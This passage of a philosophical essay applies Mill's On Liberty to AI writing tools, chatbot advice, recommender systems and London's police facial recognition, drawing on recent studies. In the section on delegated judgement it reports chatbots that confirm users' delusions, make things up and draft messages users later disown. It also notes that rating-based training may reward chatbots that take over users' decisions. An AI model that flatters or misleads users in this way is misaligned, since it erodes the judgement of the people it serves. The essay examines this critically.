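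Chapter III therefore gives a legislator something to consider when the harm principle does not settle the question. A measure may compel nobody and still leave people more alike, or less practised in choosing. This does not give the state a new power to coerce. A woman who lets a chatbot plan her week harms no one else, so the state may not forbid it. The loss matters when the state chooses among measures that compel nobody, such as how its schools teach writing or which software its libraries offer.

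Mill also thought people could resist the pressure towards sameness only in its early stages. Those who have lived for some time without diversity, he argued, soon become unable to imagine it, and come to regard any departure from the usual pattern as immoral or even monstrous.

### Can a company exercise social tyranny?

In chapter I, Mill uses "social tyranny" to mean society enforcing its own ideas as rules of conduct by means other than law. A company that runs a social network or sells a chatbot is not society, and its managers may not care how anyone lives.

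But *On Liberty* can be read to cover companies. Mill says that the rules a society enforces mostly reflect the likings of society "or of some powerful portion of it", and that where one class dominates, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests. His principle restricts what people may do to one another "individually or collectively", so it applies to the directors of a firm as much as to a crowd. In chapter III he says that whatever crushes individuality is despotism, whatever people call it. This cannot be a definition of social tyranny, because he lists better roads and schools among the influences hostile to individuality, and they would then count as tyranny.

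A narrower test follows from the definition in chapter I, which requires that there be a rule and that people suffer for breaking it. A social network that hides the posts of anyone who mocks a prevailing moral view is enforcing a rule. If its users can easily reach their audience elsewhere, the company resembles neighbours who merely avoid a man they dislike. If they cannot, they have as few means of escape as the victims of social tyranny.

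A company can also increase the penalties other people impose for speech, even if it has no rule of its own against what was said. Suppose a recommendation system shows a clumsy remark from a village meeting to a million strangers, and several thousand of them write to the speaker's employer. Mill would probably have called this the tyranny of opinion, with the company as its instrument.

A writing assistant that gives a million people similar paragraphs meets neither part of the test, because nobody has laid down a rule and nobody suffers for ignoring the suggestion. The closest thing in Mill's day was the newspaper. He wrote that the mass of people had their thinking done for them by men much like themselves, writing on the spur of the moment, and he thought the papers conveyed public opinion rather than controlled it. Calling the writing assistant a tyrant would therefore stretch his term.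 If it makes people alike, it does so as custom does, and experiments can test whether it has that effect.

### Do language models change what people write?

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) gives a reason to expect language models to make writing more alike. Developers train a model to predict the next word, which favours common continuations over rare ones, and the training text contains far more from rich, English-speaking countries than from elsewhere. People who write with a model may then pick up its patterns, and later models may be trained on what those people write. The review cites evidence that variety of style has fallen on Reddit and in scientific writing. These trends show that texts have become more alike, but they do not show what any particular writer gave up.

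In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 of them to have a chatbot, which they could use however they liked, and the other 45 to write without one. About half of the people with a chatbot used it lightly, for facts or criticism, or refused to let it write anything. The rest had it produce much of the text.

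The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Light users' essays and ratings resembled those of people without a chatbot.

Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, the comparison does not prove that heavy use made the essays neutral. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the chatbot do the writing. The heavy users' reports about their own voice are harder to dismiss, since each of them was judging an essay they had just submitted as their own.

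The team avoided this problem in another test. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received an expert's comments and revised the essay by hand. The team gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, then measured how far each revision had moved using software that represents the meaning of a text as a point in space. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and all in much the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. In general revisions, the models also cut the number of pronouns by 40 to 60% and tended to remove personal anecdotes.

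One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. When a model corrected the student's grammar, it reversed the first claim. Its version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Writers need to watch for such changes, but the test doesn't measure how often they fail to, because the students never saw the edits and so could not reject them.

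Some evidence suggests that people do let such changes through when more is at stake. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews that scientists had submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026, 21% of which detection software had classed as machine-written. For about 9,000 papers that had each received one review from a person and one from a model, they compared the two reviews. The machine-written reviews gave scores about a point higher and paid less attention to whether a paper was clear and important. The reviewers had put their names to judgements they had apparently not made. A Millian should count that as a loss of individuality, as well as a risk to science.

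### Do they narrow public argument?

Mill wanted variety in the arguments people hear as well as in style. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays by contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums, then had five leading language models answer the same questions. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other from the same group in the same debate, and they compared groups of equal size.

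In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, but only 3.4% of the models' were. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human contributors said much the same. The others wrote about topics such as religious purification rituals and the different meanings of cleanliness in different cultures. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human writers' essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the models'.

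Asking a model for a varied set of answers raised the share of unique arguments a good deal, to between 45 and 82%, depending on the model. Even then, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. All five models combined produced nearly every argument that several people had thought of, but only about two-thirds of those that only one person had thought of.

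These figures overstate the contrast with ordinary people. The newspaper invited its contributors, presumably in part because they disagreed, and five neighbours might have repeated one another more. The figures also compare models with people, rather than people who use models with people who do not. They show that the models' output is similar, but whether anyone has lost individuality depends on what users do with that output. A columnist who reads the standard answer and then looks for a better one has not become less individual.

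Another of the team's results bears on social tyranny. They tested six automatic evaluators, including programs that developers train on human ratings and use to decide which answers a model should learn to give. All six tended to score essays with common arguments higher than essays with unusual ones, though for one of them the preference among human-written essays was too small to be statistically reliable. If a university or an employer graded applicants with such a program, applicants would lose marks for unusual arguments. That penalty, which the writing assistant alone did not impose, would give people a reason to conform even if they had something else to say.

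### Does AI advice make people choose alike?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a different fear, that flattering chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of thirty. Some tasks had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of three dollars to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Depending on a random draw, they then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more flattering, or went straight to their decision.

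The ordinary chatbot mostly raised considerations that supported the participant's first inclination (62%), but it still narrowed disagreement. Without a chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were on average about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the chatbot closed roughly a fifth of that gap (0.22 standard deviations). Of 249 researchers asked for a prediction, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The more flattering chatbot left the gap about the same.

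Mill objected to unity of opinion only where it did not result from the "fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions", so this convergence may not be the sameness he feared. Two people who stop disagreeing about a tax bill because both have worked it out properly have not lost any individuality. Conlon and Schwardmann think information explains most of their result. Accuracy rose on the tasks with correct answers, and choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more points against the user's view. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves.

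That explanation is less complete for matters of taste and conscience. The gap narrowed about as much on those tasks as on the others, even though no fact settles how generous a person ought to be. Participants may have heard a consideration they had overlooked, or the chatbot may have drawn everyone towards the same moderate answer. The experiment also compared the averages of two camps, so individuals within each camp may still have differed as much as before. It followed people for about an hour, too short to show whether they came to rely on the advice. On balance, the experiment is evidence against the idea that similar choices must mean weaker judgement.

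### People who hand their judgement to a chatbot

Mill worried less about people who take advice than about people who let others choose for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such people among users of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They had language models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read them.

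They searched for conversations that might lead users to believe something false about the world, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. They called these disempowerment potential and graded each from none to severe. The potential was mild if a user occasionally asked for an opinion on a moral question, and severe if the user said they trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

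Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in under 1% of conversations about software but in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, and the chatbot wrote complete messages with emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them. In another, users described a partner's behaviour, asked whether it was manipulative, and accepted the chatbot's answer.

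The users nearly always asked for these judgements and seldom argued with the answers. They also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That is a problem if developers train chatbots to maximise user ratings, because a chatbot that took over people's decisions would earn better ratings than one that asked them what they wanted. Among conversations that users rated and sent in, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The team could not say why, but different people may have begun to send in ratings.

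The team found signs that someone had actually acted against their own values, rather than just being at risk of it, in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Some of these users had sent a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The team found no case in which a user had clearly taken on a moral judgement that was not their own. But they could detect such a case only if the user noticed and said so in the same conversation, which people who have absorbed someone else's values seldom do.

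Sharma and colleagues also measured something different from what Mill feared. They ask whether a person's beliefs, judgements and actions fit the facts and that person's values. They deliberately leave out lost skills, unless the person needs them to see clearly or to act on their values, and they point out that nobody is worse off for navigating by satellite instead of by the stars. If a man's chatbot always recommends exactly what he would have chosen after careful thought, he has lost nothing by their definition. Mill considers almost the same case, of someone "guided in some good path" without using his own judgement, and asks what he would be worth as a human being.

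To answer Mill's question, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and test how well they decide without the chatbot. The experiments on writing, argument and choice did not do this, but they make it likely that people who delegate heavily produce words, and sometimes actions, that they do not recognise as their own. It is plausible that their faculties also weaken, but that guess rests mainly on Mill's comparison of the faculties to muscles.

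### Can AI give people more to choose from?

Mill's comparison with boots also suggests a case in favour of AI. A chatbot can offer a wide choice of ways to live, as a warehouse offers a wide choice of boots. A teenager in a small town can ask how beekeepers, Quakers or lighthouse keepers live and get an answer that evening. A chatbot can also fit its advice to one person, as a bootmaker fits boots. When Kim and colleagues asked AI for varied answers, 40 to 52% of the arguments they got had no counterpart among the human contributors' arguments. Some of these may have been worth hearing, though Kim and colleagues did not test their quality.

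Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically when writing tools preserve variety. They describe a style by how often a writer uses each of a long list of words and sentence patterns. In the simplest version, each author has a preferred style *r*, everyone uses the same language model with style *q*, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly authors conform to it. Over time, each author's writing settles at

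(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*.

If λ is 0, authors keep their own styles, and if it is 1, they all write like the model. If it is 0.8 for everyone, only a fifth of the original difference between any two authors remains. Retraining the shared model on the authors' writing changes the style they converge on but does not restore their differences. Distinct styles can last indefinitely if each author has a personal model that learns partly from that author's own text.

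The mathematics also supports Mill's claim that in an age of conformity the mere refusal to follow custom is a service to others. A writer who adopts the standard style benefits from being easy to read, while the benefit of a distinctive style goes partly to other people, who enjoy the variety. Writers who consider only their own advantage may therefore conform more than would be best for everyone.

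These results come from equations and simulations, not data on real writers, and they concern style, not ideas. They also depend on the main equations' assumption that each author's preferred style never changes, which Mill would have questioned. He feared that people who go against their own nature for long enough end up with "no nature to follow". If an author's preferred style *r* drifts towards *q*, a personal model will preserve a preference that its owner picked up from an earlier model.

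Personalisation also addresses only part of Mill's argument. It accommodates the differences between people, but that alone does not develop their faculties, which Mill says grow by use. A customer can get boots that fit perfectly without learning anything about boots. Whether a personalised system develops its user's faculties depends largely on whether it leaves the user something to decide.

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, asks whether recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, films or songs each user sees, help people to be authentic. Authenticity requires people to act on desires that they endorse on reflection and to understand themselves. For example, a smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes fails the first requirement when he smokes.

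Recommender systems tend to make that kind of failure more common. On social media they rank posts largely by how likely a user is to click, comment, share or linger, and such behaviour is poor evidence of what the user would endorse. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may love it, despise it, or have been distracted, but in each case the system shows him more like it. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) that let people set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Though nobody paid them to, 78% kept limits in place to the final weeks, and the experiment cut their use by 22 minutes a day. Evidently they had been spending more time on their phones than they wanted to.

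Brown's example of the opposite effect is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". The systems showed her things she had not looked for, and she thought about why they were there and reached her own conclusion. Mill hoped people would get something close to this from living among others who are unlike them.

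Such a discovery can also be wrong. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and distances herself from her family. In fact, the system chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants systems to explain their recommendations, which would have spared Farah her mistake, and to let users say what they would like to see. More control has a drawback, though, because if House had chosen every playlist herself, she would probably never have come across the one that made her think. Brown suggests that a system could instead tell users which group their habits resemble and ask whether they want more of what that group likes, which would leave the decision with them. This works only if people answer, and Brown acknowledges that many users ignore the controls that platforms already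 offer.

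## Does state surveillance restrict liberty?

The harm principle limits compulsion and control, so it is not obvious why it should apply to a street camera, which doesn't fine people or block their way. In *The Liberal Value of Privacy*, Boudewijn de Bruin (2010) attributes this doubt to liberal sceptics about privacy, who accept that leaked information can hurt people but deny that being observed makes anyone less free. On their view, a man can practise the salsa in his office whether or not somebody is watching through the window. Two friends may feel inhibited if a stranger is listening, but nothing prevents them from talking.

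Mill never set out a theory of privacy, and he approves of people being watched in some passages and objects to it in others. In chapter V of *On Liberty* he would allow the law to require sellers of poison to record the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. Honest buyers could still buy poison, and poisoners would be easier to trace. In *Considerations on Representative Government* he opposes the secret ballot, because a vote affects other people and he wants voters to cast it "under the eye and criticism of the public". Yet in chapter III of *On Liberty* he complains that everyone lives "as under the eye of a hostile and dreaded censorship".

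These remarks are consistent if Mill welcomed scrutiny of conduct that concerns other people and feared scrutiny of conduct that does not. A street camera records both kinds, so footage that shows a pickpocket also shows who entered a mosque or left a meeting for alcoholics.

### Surveillance as part of a threat

The state usually watches people so that it can penalise some of them. A penalty deters people more when they are more likely to be caught. If the fine for an offence is £100 and the police catch one offender in a thousand, an offender pays ten pence per offence on average. If cameras let the police catch one in two, the average rises to £50. The law then compels people far more effectively, even though Parliament has not changed it.

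Surveillance used to enforce a law is part of that law's compulsion, so a Millian should judge it by the law it enforces. Cameras that catch thieves help enforce a law that prevents harm to others, but cameras that caught adults drinking at home would help enforce a law that Mill rejects. They would also make that law worse, since people have often survived such laws only because nobody could enforce them.

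This argument gives a passer-by who has no wish to steal little ground for complaint, because the cameras expose her only to penalties for things she has no right to do. If she has a complaint, it must be about being watched.

### Surveillance and conformity

Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *The ethics of trading privacy for security* (2022) that observation changes how people behave, whoever or whatever is watching, and is therefore a kind of power over them. His earlier article, *Freedom under the gaze of Big Brother* (2019), claims that even harmless surveillance violates a right to be free from observation. Sætra criticises the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who holds that surveillance produces conformity and self-censorship only where human judgement is involved.

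AI makes this disagreement important. Software that reads a million private messages and deletes the harmless ones inhibits nobody if Solove is right, but inhibits anyone who knows about it if Sætra is right. Sætra's view seems more plausible for any system that passes suspicious messages to an official. People writing to a friend cannot know which messages the software will flag, so they have a reason to write as if the official were reading.

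Sætra's evidence is less helpful. He cites the finding that a poster of a pair of eyes reduces antisocial behaviour, but nothing Mill valued is lost when people litter less. Mill feared that people would stop doing harmless things because others might disapprove, and so give up some of their individuality.

Even where surveillance makes people conform, it does not necessarily compel them. A person who dresses more soberly because of a camera, but expects no penalty, is in much the same position as one who follows fashion. This effect therefore counts against surveillance, and should be weighed against the harm that surveillance prevents. Conformity becomes compulsion when people conform because they expect the state or their neighbours to punish them for what the camera shows.

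### Lost options

De Bruin tries to answer the sceptics on their own terms, using only the idea that a person is unfree to do something if somebody else would prevent it. He describes how somebody passes on information about a person, and the recipient forms a new belief and acts on it. In one of his cases, Joseph Steffan, a top-ranked midshipman at the US Naval Academy, told his chaplain that he was gay. The chaplain told his superiors, who forced Steffan to resign. In another, a banker obtained medical records from a Maryland government database and made customers with cancer repay their loans.

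A person can lose an option even if the recipient does nothing. Many people on an airline's no-fly list never try to buy a ticket, but they are still not free to fly. De Bruin compares them to a man working in his office while somebody waits outside with the key, ready to lock the door as soon as he gets up. The man cannot leave, although the door is unlocked and he may never find out.

People may also no longer know what they are free to do. If burglars steal a bank's server, its customers don't know whether the thieves wanted the machine or the records on it. Laws against identity theft don't remove that uncertainty. Similarly, someone who once attended a radical meeting may not know whether the police kept a record of it, or whether it would count against her if she applied for a government job.

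This is the best of the three replies to the sceptics, because the harm it describes does not depend on how the observed person feels. But it applies mainly to information that somebody keeps and can use. If a machine compares an image of a face with a list and deletes the image at once, nobody has learned anything that could limit that person's options.

### Power that nobody uses

Republican political theorists (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) reject the starting point of all three replies, because they think people are free only if nobody has unaccountable power over them. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this theory to AI using the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other could make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly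 master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he will probably take care to stay in the master's favor.

Suppose an agency stores the movements of everyone in the country, taken from phones and street cameras, for use in an emergency that has never come. Its staff are honest and have never opened a file. Such a scheme is plausible. In 2002 the American press revealed Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department programme to search the population's financial, medical and educational records for signs of terrorism. It lost its funding after protests, though according to Sætra other agencies continued parts of it.

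A Millian who thinks only of compulsion has little to say against the imaginary agency, because it penalises nobody. The remaining objections are its expense, the risk of a leak, and anything people give up because they know about the files. If the agency kept its existence secret, people would give up nothing, and the third objection would disappear. That is awkward for this view, since most of them would think the secrecy made matters worse.

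De Bruin's account goes a little further. If the staff would never interfere, nobody has lost an option. But people outside the agency can't be sure of that, or of what the next director would do, so they know less about their own freedom than they did before.

A republican objects as soon as the agency can use the files without answering to anyone. The remedy is to hold the agency accountable, for example by requiring a judge's warrant for each search and letting outsiders inspect the log. An agency under such control could use its files every week to catch burglars without dominating anybody, although each arrest would be an interference. Someone who defines liberty as non-interference would therefore prefer the unaccountable agency that does nothing, while a republican would prefer the accountable one that makes arrests.

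Critics of republicanism such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that liberty depends on how likely interference is. If the agency will almost certainly never act, it has barely reduced anyone's liberty. But that likelihood can change at the next election while the agency still holds the files, and the people in them have no good way to estimate it.

Mill is closer to the republicans than his formula suggests. In chapter V he says the strongest reason for restricting what government does is the great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power. He could therefore object to the archive before anyone opened it. But he would not have accepted accountability as a complete answer. A government that answers to the voters might watch a minority because the voters want it to, and Mill wrote his first chapter against the belief that a majority's power needs no limits. A surveillance programme should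 therefore both prevent harm to others and be accountable to someone who can stop it.

### What AI changes

States have always watched people, but this used to require a large staff. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people, and still could not read every letter or follow every citizen. AI greatly reduces the labour involved.

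In live facial recognition, software turns each face that passes a camera into numbers that represent its features. It compares these with the numbers for every face on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold, officers receive an alert and compare the two pictures themselves. The software can check each passer-by against a list of 15,000 faces in a moment, which is more faces than any officer could memorise.

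Software can process stored video in the same way. Finding one man in a month of recordings from a thousand cameras once took so many hours that the police would try it only for a serious crime. With face search, they can start from a photograph and look for the places he has been. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) includes a report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. Sætra distinguishes passive observation, which nobody can use later, from active observation, which can serve as evidence. Most old security footage was close to passive in practice because nobody had time to watch it. Face search makes it active, including footage recorded before the software existed.

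Language models do something similar for messages, which they can sort by meaning. Older filters looked for particular words, so they missed people who avoided those words and flagged people who used them innocently. A language model could pick out the employees who are considering a strike even if none of them has written the word "strike".

### Does being watched change lawful behaviour?

Much of the best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about American intelligence agencies' mass collection of internet data. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read, over 32 months before and after the news. Views had been rising, but in June 2013 they dropped by between a fifth and a third, and then kept falling. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller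 decline, of a few per cent, in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so something else could explain part of the change. For example, interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, so a war or a bombing in the earlier period makes interest in the later one look low by comparison. The two results support each other, since they come from different websites and concern the same kind of topic. They make it likely that publicity about surveillance deters some people from lawful reading, but they do not show how long the effect lasts. They also concern reading at home, where people had expected to be alone, so a camera in a busy street could have a smaller effect.

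The most careful study of facial recognition and protest, published in 2023 by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined records of Chinese police contracts for the technology with news reports of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison would have made the cameras appear to cause protests. The economists instead relied on the fact that people protest more in good weather, and compared how much good weather increased unrest in different places. The increase was smaller where the police had already bought more of the technology.

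This is fairly strong evidence that the technology helps an authoritarian state suppress protest, but it doesn't show how. People may have stayed at home for fear of being identified, or the police may have arrested the organisers beforehand. It is also weak evidence about countries where being identified at a march does not lead to punishment, because people's fear of the cameras probably depends on what they expect the state to do with the pictures.

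The British evidence is mostly testimony. Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the High Court that she had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation because the police had said they would use live facial recognition. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival. She campaigns against the technology, so her reaction may not be typical. Since the police normally announce deployments in advance, researchers could compare attendance at similar events with and without facial recognition, which would give a legislator much better evidence.

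### How London's police use live facial recognition

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) usually mount the cameras on a marked van and put up signs. According to Holgate and Farbey's (2026) judgment in Carlo's case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, if a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system immediately deletes its numerical data and blurs the face on the officers' screens. If it does match, officers decide whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is not enough for an arrest.

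The September 2024 policy allows three uses. The police may look for wanted people at crime hotspots, or for missing people where they are likely to be. They may protect important infrastructure, or events where they have intelligence of a threat. And they may look for a particular person whom they have specific reason to expect at a place.

In the eight months after the policy took effect, the Met scanned 1,707,194 faces in 130 deployments, according to an analysis by the Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician. The watchlists held 15,537 people on average, of whom the system identified about nine, or 0.06%, per deployment.

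### The police's case

The Metropolitan Police's argument for live facial recognition is about harm to others. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests. More than a quarter concerned violence against women and girls, and the suspects included men wanted for rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. The Met had made over 1,400 arrests with the technology since it began using it, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of those arrested.

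False alerts were rare. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for the more than three million faces scanned in the same year, or about ten people. There were twelve false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, and in four of these cases officers did not approach the person.

A fair comparison also has to consider what the police would do without face matching. Officers could carry photographs and stop anyone who looks similar, but people are poor at recognising strangers, and such stops would depend much more on each officer's guesses and prejudices. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that automation can reduce domination by leaving less to an official's discretion, provided that citizens can challenge the result. Face matching offers some support for this argument, because an alert gives an officer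 a reason to approach one person and leave the rest of the crowd alone.

Surveillance can also protect liberty. A woman who does not dare to walk home because a violent former partner has breached a court order has lost much of her liberty. Mill called security "the most vital of all interests" in *Utilitarianism*. Anyone who accepts his principle should agree that finding a man wanted for rape is a proper purpose for state power. The remaining questions are whether finding him requires scanning everyone on the street, and what harm the scanning does.

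### Is it necessary?

The number of arrests does not show how many of these people would have stayed free without the cameras, since the police might have found some of them at home the following week. The case for the technology depends on the additional arrests, and in particular on how much harm they prevented.

The Metropolitan Police used a pilot in Croydon, south London, to try to show that live facial recognition reduces crime. It fixed cameras to street furniture for six months from October 2025. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%. These figures only compare the area with its own past, so they do not establish that the cameras caused the fall. Crime may also have been falling in similar districts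 without cameras, and another police operation or a change in reporting could have had the same effect. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), so the police made about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

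The results on the railways were much worse. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. They got one false match, and no arrests came directly from the technology. The difference suggests that the technology's usefulness depends heavily on the place and the watchlist, so success in Croydon does not justify cameras everywhere.

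Under the Met's policy, the senior officer must refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, a test of necessity that Mill could have accepted. But an earlier stage is easy to pass because of how the policy defines a crime hotspot. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and treats one as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district. Even a quiet district has hotspots, because some part of it must always be in the top quarter. The Met may also place cameras up to about 300 metres from a hotspot. For a Millian, an area does not pose a definite risk of damage just because its crime figures are worse than those of most of its district.

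The watchlist raises a similar problem. At a hotspot, it may include people whom the police suspect of violence or terrorism, but also people wanted for theft, drug or immigration offences common in that place. Mill would object to using even accurate cameras to enforce a law against possessing drugs for personal use, because he would object to the law itself.

Commenting on the Met's annual report, Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* points out that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the list also includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are complying. One such check in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence. But the figure does show that police use the system for more than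 finding fugitives.

### What does it cost?

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people in areas affected by violence, passed police facial recognition cameras near London Bridge in February 2024. The system matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breach of bail after allegedly attacking Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. This was plainly compulsion, though Thompson had done nothing. The Metropolitan Police later paid him a settlement.

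Such mistakes will become more common if watchlists grow. If *N* people are on the list and *q* is the chance that an innocent passer-by resembles any one of them closely enough to trigger an alert, the chance of a false alert is roughly

*N* × *q*.

In tests by the National Physical Laboratory at a threshold of 0.6, a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert was about 1 in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 people and 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. That makes *q* about 1 in 60 million. At that threshold, a list of a million people would produce a false alert for about one passer-by in sixty. The Met has since raised its threshold to 0.64, which reduces false alerts but makes the system more likely to miss people on the list.

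Mistakes may also fall unequally. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference by race or gender, but eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved Black people. The Met replied that ten cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, which is fair, but also a reason to keep counting. Essex Police paused their own deployments over such risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

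For the millions whom the system does not flag, the loss of liberty is smaller and harder to measure. The system deletes their data at once, so de Bruin's argument about lost options hardly applies to them. But they still have to submit to a check they did not agree to, and avoiding it can have bad consequences. Carlo described seeing officers stop people for covering their faces near the cameras, and said one officer told her that doing so was suspicious. The court refused to admit her statement because it did not bear on the legal question. If her account is right, the police were penalising people for declining to be scanned, and the sceptics are wrong to claim that a camera compels nobody.

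On these figures, the police probably pass Mill's test if they send a camera van for an afternoon to a place with serious violence, use it to look for people wanted for serious crimes, and keep no other faces. The intrusion on each passer-by is slight, and some of the wanted people could do grave harm. The case is much weaker at a demonstration, where people who stay away because of the cameras give up a liberty that Mill protected almost without exception. The Equality and Human Rights Commission also wants the police to have a stronger justification there. In its policy, the Met tells officers to consider whether cameras would deter protesters or worshippers, but the police still make the decision.

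Permanent cameras are harder to justify than a camera van because people who live or work nearby cannot avoid them. The Met planned to switch on permanent live facial recognition in Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026. Even if the system deletes every unmatched face, a later government could use the same equipment to store them. The republican objection therefore applies more strongly to permanent cameras than to a van.

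The purposes of live facial recognition are widening too. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes government documents on using it for administrative immigration enforcement. A person who has overstayed a visa may be no danger to anybody, so the government would have to explain what harm to others the scanning prevents, and it cannot do so by citing the arrests of violent men in Croydon.

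### Who controls the watchers?

At the end of 2026 Britain had no statute specifically for live facial recognition, whereas the European Union had banned some police uses of it. British police relied on their general powers, human rights and data protection law, and their own policies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, because the force had no clear criteria for whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras.

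Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy had the same fault. In April 2026 the High Court disagreed, finding that the policy limited officers' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary decisions (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). The Met called this an important victory for public safety, but the judges stressed that they were not deciding whether the technology was a good idea. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court never considered whether using the technology was necessary, because the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. The court also declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Thompson said he intended to appeal.

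The ruling partly meets the republican concern, because officers must now follow published rules. But the Met wrote those rules and can rewrite them, and its own senior officers authorise each deployment. On 4 November the government promised legislation and an independent watchdog, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The proposed Police Reform Bill would cover England and Wales. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the existing commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras supported the plan but wanted Parliament to define the safeguards. The most important detail will be whether the watchdog can stop a deployment and remove names from a watchlist, or only publish a report afterwards.

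## May the state act on predictions of crime?

People are on a facial recognition watchlist because of something the police already know or suspect about them. Crime prediction picks out streets or people before anyone has committed the crime.

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill accepts that a government should take precautions against crime as well as punish it, but he thinks the power to prevent crime is far easier to abuse than the power to punish it. A court has to show what a man did before punishing him, whereas an official who wants to prevent crime can object to almost anything, because almost any lawful freedom can be described, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier. For example, the freedom to use cash makes tax evasion easier, and the freedom to walk about at night makes burglary easier. Checking the facts will not stop the official, because such objections can be accurate.

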